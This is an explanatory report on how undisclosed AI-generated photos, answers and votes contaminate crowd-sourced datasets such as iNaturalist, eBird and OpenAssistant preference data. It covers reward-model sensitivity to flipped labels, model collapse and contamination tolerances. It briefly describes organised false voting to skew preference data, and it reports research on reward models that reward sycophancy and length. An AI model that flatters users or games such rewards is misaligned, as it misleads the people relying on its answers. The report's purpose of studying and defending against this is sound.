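# Keeping crowd-sourced training and feedback data free of undisclosed synthetic content

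## How volunteer-built datasets work and how false material gets in

Many AI systems learn from material that large numbers of people supply, some as volunteers and some for small payments. Contributors send in photographs and sound recordings, name the animals in them, write texts, and say which of two machine-written answers they prefer. Scientists rely on similar crowds in citizen science, where volunteers collect or classify research data. Generative AI tools can now produce a convincing photograph or paragraph in seconds. Synthetic content is text, images, sound or labels that an AI model produced or substantially altered, and some of it enters these datasets as if it came from a camera or a person. Contamination is any falsely described material in a dataset, such as a generated photo labeled as a real sighting or a model's answer labeled as a human one.

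A photograph on iNaturalist, a website and app where people post the wildlife they come across, seemed to show a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil. The species lives in North America, and nobody had recorded one in that part of Brazil before. The bird was an epaulet oriole, a common species. Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, explains in the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* that the photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool added parts of a red-winged blackbird. Ryan, in *The Creatures Born From Code*, describes the edit as innocent and says the image is now hidden from the database.

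Ordinary photo editing changes the brightness or colour of what the camera recorded. Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* explains that some AI editors instead generate a new picture. That picture can differ from the animal in ways the photographer never asked for, as in the Brazilian case, where the oriole in the picture lost its yellow.

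Lees and his co-authors did this again for a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026. They gave Google's Gemini 3 a different photograph, of a real epaulet oriole from Amazonian Brazil, with the words "make this look better". Gemini produced an almost perfect red-winged blackbird, a bird from another genus. They expected the image to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers, but they don't present this as a test result. eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's bird-sighting database, reproduces the commentary's figure in its policy on AI images.

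### One photograph's path through iNaturalist

An iNaturalist record begins when someone uploads a photo or a sound. The app fills in the date, time and location automatically, according to Scientific American. iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* classifies an observation as verifiable if it has a date, map coordinates, a photo or sound, and a subject that is not captive or cultivated. It is then labeled "Needs ID", and other users propose names for the organism. Once more than two-thirds of them agree, normally on a species, the record becomes "Research Grade". If it lacks one of the basic requirements, or if users vote that something is wrong with it, it becomes "Casual".

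iNaturalist shares records that have Research Grade status and an open licence with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database that researchers use to map where species live (iNaturalist, 2025). A false record in GBIF can make a species appear to have moved when it has not.

Identifiers judge what a picture shows. Three competent birders could all have identified the edited oriole as a red-winged blackbird, and they would have been right about the picture. Their agreement would not have shown which bird was on the branch in Brazil. Users can vote that a photo does not accurately depict the organism or the scene, but someone has to become suspicious first. The altered oriole is a fluent fake, meaning a false submission that shows none of the usual signs of carelessness or error.

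Identifiers are also more suspicious of some records than others. In the iNaturalist forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a user who had posted real and generated pictures side by side pointed out that many identifiers confirm familiar species from the quick-review screen, without opening the full record. Another participant thought that identifiers may flag images mainly when something is out of range and they take a second look. That participant wasn't very worried about fakes of common species, reasoning that one more false record of a common bird hardly matters. This is fair for a range map, but less so when the pictures are used to train a model to recognize the bird.

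The photographs are also used to train the model that suggests identifications to users, and the entry conditions here are looser. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species needs at least 100 photos and 60 observations before the model can include it, and no observation may supply more than five photos. Observations with a matching community identification get priority, but they do not have to be Research Grade. iNaturalist requires a community identification only for the photos it uses to validate and test the model, so a photo that no second person has confirmed can still help train it. A single false observation could supply up to five in a hundred photos for a species that barely reaches the minimum, but only a negligible share for a species with many thousands.

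eBird's companion archive, the Macaulay Library, likewise trains Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sounds. Hawking (2026), in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*, describes the loop that might follow: bad pictures make the app worse, the app then misleads honest birdwatchers, and their mistaken records become the next round of training data. His argument rests on the general rule that unreliable data makes an unreliable model. He cites no measured fall in Merlin's accuracy.

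### One comparison's path through a preference dataset

Preference data records which of two answers people like better. Developers of large language models (LLMs, AI models that have learned from text to write and to answer questions) use it in training because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. Feedback data, meaning the ratings, votes and corrections that users give an AI system, may also go into training.

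Paid workers produce much of this material, and companies often keep it private. In 2023, the OpenAssistant project tried to build an open equivalent with volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed to 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The models of that period are long out of date, but the project published its procedure in unusual detail, including the number of reviewers for each message, so readers can follow a single comparison from start to finish.

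Volunteers wrote prompts, such as a question about why a basil plant keeps dying. Prompt-writing was so popular that a lottery decided which prompts went further. Three other volunteers reviewed each chosen prompt for spam and unsuitable content. If it passed, more volunteers wrote replies in the role of the assistant, with at most two replies to each message under the settings in force when the paper appeared. Each reply also went through three reviews. Volunteers then read the conversation and dragged the replies into order of preference, and the project merged three such rankings into one.

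The merged ranking trains a reward model, which is a model that learns from preference data to predict which answers people prefer. Kilcher and colleagues took a language model and replaced its last layer, the part that predicts the next word, with one that puts out a single number, the score *r* of a reply. For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y_w* and a rejected reply *y_l*, training tries to make this quantity small:

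loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the predicted probability that people prefer *y_w*. If both replies have the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred reply scores two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss rises to about 2.13, and training shifts the scores strongly in the other direction. With more than two replies, the loss is the average over all pairs.

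This formula doesn't include who made a choice or why, so a comparison entered the wrong way round affects the scores as much as an honest one.

In the last stage, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A volunteer's judgment in the dying basil example therefore has some influence on answers to questions the volunteer never saw. This makes the method attractive, but it also means a false preference can affect more than its own entry in the dataset.

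In OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote the replies that other volunteers ranked. Developers more often have people rank a model's output, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models. The difference matters for contamination because OpenAssistant needed both the replies and the rankings to come from people. When people rank a model's output, the replies are supposed to be machine-written, and only the rankings have to be human.

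The project closed in October 2023. In *4th November 2023*, Willison (2023) relays the founder's explanation that other teams had used the data in their own training, but that the organisers could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

### Four kinds of contamination

*Wholly generated material* is not based on a real original. Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist whom Ryan interviewed, saw a picture on iNaturalist of a dead leaf mantis that a user claimed to have found in a Malaysian forest. The animal did not exist, and its head shape, antennae and body patterning were unlike anything Anderson had seen. In November 2025 a Scottish birding site received a picture of a willow tit, which is very rare in the north-east of the country, at a bird feeder. Lees noticed that its feet and beak were deformed. Both fakes had flaws, and both men knew the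 animals well enough to spot them. *Synthetic Species* (2026), a paper on the risk to taxonomy, warns of fabricated species and false distribution data.

In text datasets, the equivalent problem is an answer pasted from elsewhere. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers not to copy text from other sources, including ChatGPT, and the organisers banned those they caught and deleted their contributions. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that these measures could not remove everything. The dataset also contains 8,576 messages that the project discloses as synthetic, which are not contamination because anyone using the data can exclude them.

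*Real material altered by AI* starts as a true record, which the alteration then makes less accurate. The oriole is one example. Another is a photo of a grasshopper sparrow that eBird uses as a warning. An AI "enhancement" tool removed the food from the bird's bill, drew a false lower bill in its place, and added a dark stripe beside the throat, which many sparrows have but grasshopper sparrows lack. eBird acknowledges that its own curators could find such a picture very hard to detect. Noise reduction can damage sound recordings in a similar way by erasing the qualities that distinguish one call from another. The equivalent in text is an answer that a volunteer writes and then has a chatbot rewrite.

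There is no clear line between edited and AI-generated images. eBird gives the example of a contributor who submits a real photo of a Puerto Rican woodpecker and an AI-generated "clearer version" in which the bird's plumage, posture and habitat are different. In the iNaturalist forum thread *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a user describes checking pictures for the hidden watermark that Google's tools embed. The watermark shows that Google's AI was used, but not whether it generated the picture or only edited it.

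*A model's judgement entered as a person's* leaves the texts and pictures unchanged. For example, a volunteer ranking two replies might ask a chatbot which is better and submit its choice. Similarly, an identifier on iNaturalist can accept the software's suggestion without looking at the photo, so what appears to be a second opinion is only the software's. OpenAssistant's phrase search could not detect this, because a ranking contains no words to search. Kilcher and colleagues also note that a few very active users supplied a large share of the data, and that some users may have automated their entries. One such user could affect many comparisons.

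In *organised manipulation*, people submit large amounts of false material to change a result, either alone with many accounts or together. They may or may not use AI. For example, a hundred people can simply agree to vote down every answer of a certain kind. OpenAssistant gave its moderators a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had collected. Moderators could use it to find people whose contributions others disliked, but a group that submitted pleasant, plausible material would have ranked near the bottom.

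Opinions differ on how much deliberate disruption citizen science should expect. One participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* asked who would deliberately try to disrupt iNaturalist at scale, and thought moderators could deal with a handful of offenders as they already deal with people who reuse photos from the internet. That seems a reasonable assumption for a wildlife site. It is less reasonable for data that determines how a widely used AI system answers, because a company, a political group or a bored teenager might see something to gain by tampering with it.

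### Innocent and deliberate cases

Contamination other than organised manipulation can come from honest people, and on the wildlife sites it mostly seems to. Well-meant retouching, for example, can spoil a photo as a scientific record. Lees told Ryan that clumsy noise removal and "beautifying" are probably much more common than attempts to pass off a generated image as a record. iNaturalist tells its users that people almost always use such editing tools in good faith, and that many newcomers do not know their photos serve as scientific evidence.

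This evidence covers only the cases that someone noticed. People who enhance a holiday photo don't try to hide it and will often explain what happened when asked, so they are easier to detect than careful forgers, who conceal what they did. The detected cases, most of them in good faith, are therefore a poor guide to the undetected ones. False material is also much older than AI. In the eighteenth century Linnaeus listed a butterfly, the Charlton brimstone, that turned out to be a common brimstone with spots painted on its wings. It remains unclear whether anyone meant to deceive.

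Volunteers can also add synthetic text to preference data without meaning any harm. OpenAssistant asked for replies that were polite, concise, factually sound and free of spelling mistakes, and it awarded extra points when other users ranked a reply highly. A conscientious volunteer with shaky English had good reason to use ChatGPT for help, and might have thought this helped the project.

The same file does the same harm to the dataset whatever the contributor's motive, but the motive affects how platforms respond. Both wildlife platforms generally begin with an explanation and a request for the original file, and reserve harsher measures for people who persist or who set out to deceive. iNaturalist may suspend an account without warning if the posting is clearly malicious or on a large scale.

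### Recording a fact and recording a judgement

A sighting is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The bird in Brazil was an epaulet oriole, and neither the edit to its photo, its photographer's beliefs, nor any number of votes for a blackbird could change that. Reviewers can therefore check a sighting by asking for the unedited file, comparing the record with the species' known range, or sending another observer to the place.

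If two people on iNaturalist give the same animal incompatible species names, at least one of them is wrong. When a volunteer reports liking one answer better than another, there is nothing to check the report against except the volunteer's own judgement. The next person may prefer the other answer without either of them being mistaken. Kilcher and colleagues collected several rankings of each set of replies because people's preferences vary so much.

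Unlike a sighting, a preference can therefore be false because of who made the judgement. If a volunteer copies a chatbot's choice, the record is false because it reports a judgement the volunteer never made, even if the choice is sensible or the one they would have made unaided. An eccentric choice is still a true record if it is the contributor's own. Checking a preference means finding out who made the judgement, and the content of the answer gives little help with that.

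Organisers can still check part of a comparison much as they would check a sighting. OpenAssistant instructed its rankers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to leave their personal beliefs aside, and whether a reply gets a date wrong does not depend on who ranks it. Developers have to ask people about tone, tact and the right amount of detail, because they have nothing else to consult.

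## Deciding how much contamination a dataset can bear

Organisers of a large volunteer-built dataset cannot expect to keep out every synthetic item, so they have to decide how many they can accept. A single percentage for the whole dataset is a poor guide. Suppose ten synthetic pictures get into a collection of 100,000 photographs of a common species. They make up 0.01% of it and will hardly change a classifier trained on it. Ten synthetic pictures added to 40 genuine photographs of a rare species would make up 20% of that collection, but a dataset containing both species would be only about 0.02% synthetic overall.

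Average error rates hid problems of this kind long before generated images were common. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) checked the 269 wildlife categories in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs widely used to train and test image classifiers. The average error rate was 15.5% for categories covering a single species and 9.2% for broader ones. Yet 90% of the pictures labeled as the European goldfinch were mislabeled, and most of those showed the American goldfinch. For the kit fox, 92% were mislabeled, because "kit" also means a young fox of any species.

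Classifiers are also less accurate on rare species to begin with. In *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), a bird classifier had an error rate of about 4% with 10,000 training images per species, and the rate more than doubled with each tenfold cut, which implies more than 16% at 100 images per species. Adding photographs of common species did not improve accuracy on rare ones. Wrong labels may also be harder to find among rare species. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) cites a study in which high loss and low confidence, the usual signs of a wrong label, did not distinguish wrong labels from right ones in rare categories, though other results conflict with this.

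AI-generated text is spread unevenly across the web. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about four-fifths of the growth in AI-written or AI-edited pages comes from poorly connected sites at the edges of the web. A dataset drawn from obscure sites may therefore contain far more AI-generated text than the web-wide average suggests.

### Random error and error that leans one way

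The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Say 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a fifth of the votes come out reversed at random. A's recorded share is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. If the true share is *p* and the fraction of reversed votes is ε, the recorded share is:

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

A's lead shrinks, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the votes are reversed. Collecting more votes reduces random variation and makes the smaller lead easier to detect, but it does not restore the lead to its true size.

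Now suppose a fifth of the voters ask the same chatbot, and the chatbot always picks B. A's share falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, and B wins. Collecting more votes in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Developers can correct for random reversals if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model:

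corrected loss = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(w, l) is the ordinary loss for a recorded winner *w* and loser *l*, and L(l, w) is the loss with the two swapped. When ε is 0, the formula gives the ordinary loss. When ε is 0.5, the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information. The formula assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it does not fit the chatbot example.

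### Effects on a species classifier

Some disagreement among honest volunteers seems to improve a classifier. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in Kenya and Tanzania. The researchers accepted a label when 100%, 90% or 66% of volunteers agreed, trained classifiers on 700 images per species, and tested them against an expert's identifications. Training on more disputed labels improved overall accuracy, especially on pictures that volunteers found hard.

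A strict threshold throws out difficult pictures, and a looser one brings them back along with some mistakes. The experiment measures both effects together, so it does not show that wrong labels are useful. When Hockerts and colleagues kept the original imbalance between species, accuracy rose for common species and fell for rare ones, and the classifier's mistakes came to resemble the volunteers'.

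*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) estimated that one unchecked bird picture from the web was about half as valuable as a verified one. Using unchecked pictures is a good trade-off when the web supplies thousands of them, but not for a species with only 40.

The goldfinch pictures in ImageNet are an example of one-sided error. A classifier trained on pictures like these would learn to give the American bird the European bird's name, and more of them would reinforce the mistake. AI retouching may also cause one-sided errors, since both of the retouched epaulet orioles came out as red-winged blackbirds. Two pictures are weak evidence, but if editing tools tend to make less familiar birds look like much-photographed ones, their errors will be concentrated in the same few species.

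### Effects on a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger, 33%.

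Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best answer to each. At 50% reversed, the picks were no better than random. The reward model's scores still rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

The effect also depended on which comparisons were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% that were closest, the smaller model changed its choice in 40% of test pairs, compared with only 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest winners. This is worrying if raters turn to a chatbot mainly when they cannot decide.

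*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance of random error. Its reward model scored 0.804 on the RewardBench test set with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half random, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all random. These percentages of random labels seem more reassuring than Wu's partly because a random label is still right about half the time, so making half the labels random reverses only about a quarter of them. One systematic error, a uniform shift in the ratings, also did almost no harm.

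The harmful errors favour a feature that the reward model can detect in the answers, such as length or flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models tend to absorb these errors, and that a larger dataset does not reliably remove them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and LLM judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to expose such biases. The tested features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training can also greatly amplify a slight excess of long answers among the preferred ones.

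However, a reward model can develop a bias that its training data lacks. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a training set whose preferred texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 707. The reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.533. To find out how contamination affected a model, organisers therefore need to compare it with one trained without the contamination.

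### Loss of variety

Model-written answers can each be good and still make a dataset less varied. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes a study in which paid workers summarised scientific abstracts and a classifier labelled each summary as human-written or LLM-generated. The LLM summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of sameness, against 27.1% for the human ones. They also kept more of the abstracts' key terms, 40.1% against 31.2%. The classifier may exaggerate the difference in sameness, since it is likely to catch the most typical LLM prose. Even so, the LLM summaries seem to have been both better summaries and a poorer record of how people summarise.

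Synthetic content makes a dataset less varied even if contributors use different chatbots. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that comments from several LLMs were less varied than human comments, although the models were prompted to address different aspects of a subject.

### The dispute over model collapse

If models train on the output of earlier models, the narrowing may build up from one generation to the next, which researchers call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points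 when later generations saw none of the original text, but the damage was minor when each generation received a random 10% of it.

Rare material disappears first because a sample can miss it entirely. Something that occurs once in 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000, and in that case the next model has no examples to learn it from.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that people rarely delete old data when new data arrives. They trained a series of small models on children's stories, and in each round they either replaced the old stories with synthetic ones or added the synthetic ones to the old. For a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, the loss on test stories began at 1.82. By the fourth round, it had risen to 2.39 with replacement and fallen to 1.74 with accumulation. By the tenth round,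 it had reached 2.91 with replacement. Replacing the old stories with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one still gave a loss of 2.18 in round four, so dataset size did not fully explain the difference.

They also proved a result for a simple linear model. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the error after *n* rounds is the first model's error multiplied by:

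1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.65 times its starting value however long the process runs.

There are two reasons for caution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so the original data was already fairly uniform. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

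Researchers disagree partly about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams had looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation paper, and his colleagues think the catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic set-ups, but they take the loss of rare material seriously.

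Later work has not settled the question. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes an argument that accumulation only delays the decline. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. By contrast, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies repeatedly estimating a bell curve when fresh real data arrives unmarked among the generated data, and finds that collapse is avoidable in that setting even as the real share dwindles.

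Damage from synthetic text does not always show in overall scores. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained five small models only on their own output for eleven generations. In GPT-2's text, question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Yet standard measures of sentence complexity rose, which made the text look richer.

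A crowd-sourced dataset falls between the two experimental designs. On a wildlife site, fakes are usually added to an archive of genuine photographs, which resembles accumulation. But when a developer pays for 10,000 human answers and 3,000 come from a chatbot, those 3,000 replace human answers. Older human data may limit the harm, but only if it covers the same subjects and languages.

### The case for model-made labels

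Some researchers would question whether such a developer has lost anything. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite studies in which LLM labels were more accurate or more consistent than human ones. People are also not very steady judges. Wu asked 50 paid participants to compare answers, then secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. The participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of cases.

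Developers also train on model output deliberately. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures. When model-rephrased web pages made up a third of the text, training reached the same quality five to ten times faster with large datasets. Newly generated "textbooks" did worse than web text when used alone, and mixtures with one-third textbooks worked better than those with two-thirds. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system that generates new examples, has a strong labeler answer them, and adds them to the existing data.

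One reply is that the harm comes from undisclosed substitution. Kang and colleagues could find a good mixture because they knew which text was synthetic, how it was made and how much there was. Disclosure also makes errors easier to trace. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model judged answers under written principles that discourage sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement with the user. A reward model fitted to its judgements rewarded sycophancy anyway. The researchers could see this and increase the penalty because the reward was made up of separate, named qualities.

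The reply holds well for general training text and for questions with a checkable answer, such as which species appears in a genuine photograph. The origin of a correct label has little effect on the classifier, and disclosure lets developers test the labels for shared mistakes.

When a project collects preferences or opinions, disclosure lets the developer remove a chatbot's votes, but it does not supply the human votes the project set out to collect. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* suggests that researchers ask whether they want data that represents people, and whether the diversity of those people matters. If both are true, even an accurate model cannot replace human contributors. Similarly, a generated photograph cannot serve as evidence of a sighting, even if the contributor discloses that it was generated.

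### Setting a tolerance for each use and subgroup

The harm a synthetic file does depends on how the data is used. The altered oriole photograph would barely affect a classifier trained on many thousands of red-winged blackbird photographs, but on a range map it was the only evidence for that species in central Brazil. The tolerance for contamination is therefore zero for first records in a new region, and someone has to check each one.

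For training data, organisers can convert a tolerated percentage of fakes into a number of files. A subgroup with *n* genuine items and a tolerated share *c* can contain up to *cn*/(1 − *c*) fakes. At an illustrative 5%, a species with 100,000 genuine photographs can have about 5,260 fakes, and one with 40 can have two. The right percentage depends on how the classifier responds to fakes and how much harm a mistake would do.

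Test data needs a much stricter limit than training data. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) observes that models can be trained with some wrong labels, but that measuring their performance requires clean data. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%, and a worse one that makes the same errors as the labels can score higher.

For preference data, the limit on contamination depends on how evenly people are split. If a share *p* of people prefer one answer and all the false votes go to the other, the result becomes a tie when false votes reach 1 − 1/(2*p*) of the total.

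| Genuine support for the preferred answer | One-sided false votes that produce a tie |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |

Data used only to find which of two answers is clearly better can contain far more contamination than data used to study fine differences in tone. Contamination may need to be measured separately by language, topic or group of contributors, since a large number of false votes in one language can go unnoticed in the overall total.

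When arithmetic is not enough, organisers can run a small version of Wu's experiment. They take a carefully checked sample, add the kind of contamination they expect, at levels of, say, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and train a model on each version. The tolerance is the highest level at which the model still performs acceptably on the worst-affected subgroup. For reward models, they should track both accuracy and the gap between scores, and test one-sided contamination separately from random errors.

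Ordinary mistakes already in a dataset reduce how much synthetic content it can bear. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an error-finding program flagged 39% of HH-RLHF as possibly mislabeled. The true figure may be much lower, because such a program cannot distinguish a mistake from an unusual taste. But Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of its comparisons were close calls.

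Organisers can then compare each tolerance with a cautious estimate of how much synthetic content has got through. They need an audit to make that estimate. In small subgroups, the formula may allow less than one fake item. For a species with 40 genuine photographs, a 1% tolerance allows 0.4 fakes, so someone has to check every photograph.

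## Setting rules and asking for proof of origin

Synthetic content is easiest to stop before anyone submits it, and organisers can start by telling contributors what they will accept. iNaturalist and eBird, whose rules also cover the Macaulay Library, publish lists of permitted and banned edits.

The two lists are mostly the same. eBird and iNaturalist allow cropping, ordinary adjustments to brightness, contrast and colour, and focus stacking, which combines several shots into one that is sharp throughout. Both ban replacing the sky, removing objects, and generative fill, which fills a selected area with content made by software. eBird's ban includes painting out a branch in front of the bird. Both also ban AI upscaling, which enlarges a picture by adding detail the camera did not record. Photographers can also break the rules without AI. One of eBird's examples is a photo of a bald eagle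 whose feathers changed colour because the photographer adjusted the shadows too much.

iNaturalist accepts AI-assisted noise reduction in photos, while eBird accepts it only at very low levels and warns that many tools add false detail even at their default setting. For sound recordings, eBird bans all noise reduction, but iNaturalist permits filters that isolate a sound. iNaturalist also allows the automatic processing that phones apply, since photographers have little control over it.

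Both sites prefer a blurry original to an enhanced copy. Identifiers can respond to a blurry photo by naming only the genus or family, but enhancement adds invented detail that they can't tell apart from what the camera recorded. eBird gives the example of a low-resolution photo of a large ground-finch. Upscaling smoothed the feathers until they looked painted, so eBird accepts the small original and rejects the larger version. Observers who got no photo can submit a written description or a sketch made at the time.

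### Naming acts and not intentions

eBird applies its bans whether or not the contributor meant to alter the animal. A rule against misleading pictures would not stop someone who thinks an edit is an improvement. A rule against AI "enhance" tools is easier to follow, because it names the tool and does not ask photographers to judge the result. The word "AI" alone is also too vague. In *AI edited vs AI generated images*, iNaturalist users could not agree on whether a camera's built-in processing counts as AI. One of them suggested asking how much freedom the software may take with the picture, whatever anyone calls it.

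The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar approach with its paper reviewers in 2026. It barred some from using LLMs at all. The others could ask an LLM to explain background concepts, find related work or polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors.

A preference task can draw the same line, although translation makes it harder. A rater who puts both answers through a translation tool is comparing the translations, and a stiff English reply may come out graceful in Vietnamese. A draft rule might look like this:

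| What the rater does | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translates the task instructions | Allowed | The answers stay as they were |
| Translates the two answers | Not allowed; skip the item | The rater would be judging the translation |
| Checks a fact with a web search | Allowed | Accuracy does not depend on the rater's taste |
| Corrects the grammar of a written reason after voting | Allowed if disclosed | The vote already exists |
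| Asks a model to summarise or compare the answers before voting | Not allowed | The summary may steer the choice |
| Asks a model which answer is better | Not allowed, even if the rater agrees | The vote may be the model's |

Organisers who want raters to have some AI help can choose when to provide it. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, raters first chose between two responses and explained why. They then saw an AI-generated list of the information in each response and could revise their choice. A project that keeps both the original and final choices can measure how often raters changed their choice after seeing the list.

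Some commercial projects are stricter. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI's models. The instructions ban all AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. A total ban is easier to explain, but it is hardest on people working in a second language.

Researchers who use crowds tend to be more lenient. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 120 who said what uses they would accept, 61 would allow LLM help in some cases. Twenty-two mentioned editing or grammar, and six mentioned help for non-native speakers. Fourteen would never allow it.

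### How far people follow the rules

The most detailed experiments date from July 2023 and are reported in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues first asked 161 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants, to summarise medical abstracts, and gave them no instructions about AI. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and on ChatGPT and GPT-4 output, they estimated LLM use at 33% to 35%, depending on the method of counting.

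They then divided 720 workers at random into nine groups. Some read an indirect request to use their own words, some read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and the rest read neither. Within each of these conditions, some workers saw the abstract as an image, and others could not copy and paste. The classifier's estimates of LLM use were:

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | No copying and pasting |
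|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut LLM use by a little over 40%. Across all nine groups, the direct request and both obstacles had statistically significant effects, but the indirect request did not. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstracts' key terms, so the request seems to have made their summaries slightly worse.

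The direct request may have affected workers' honesty more than their behaviour. Veselovsky and colleagues also asked workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. Among workers who faced no obstacle, the direct request lowered the classifier's estimate of ChatGPT use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, but the share who admitted using it fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Each group had only about 80 workers, so these figures are rough. Even so, a fall in admitted use does not prove that a rule is working.

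These numbers are out of date. ChatGPT gained the ability to read images in September 2023, two months after the experiment, so showing text as an image is no longer much of an obstacle to using it.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They flagged participants who admitted using an LLM or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's older marketplace for small online tasks. They could not confirm individual cases, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

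Before the survey, Xu and Malkin asked another group of Prolific participants to agree to complete it without AI. The number of flagged participants fell from four to none, which could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they tried disabling copy and paste. They estimated that at least 27.5% of that group may still have used LLMs, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Some participants appear to have switched off the survey's tracking code.

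Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste on because of these poor answers, though they suspect that Mechanical Turk itself may have been largely responsible for them. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend disabling copy and paste where feasible. The restriction probably matters less for preference tasks, since a rater can show a chatbot a screenshot and then click on an answer.

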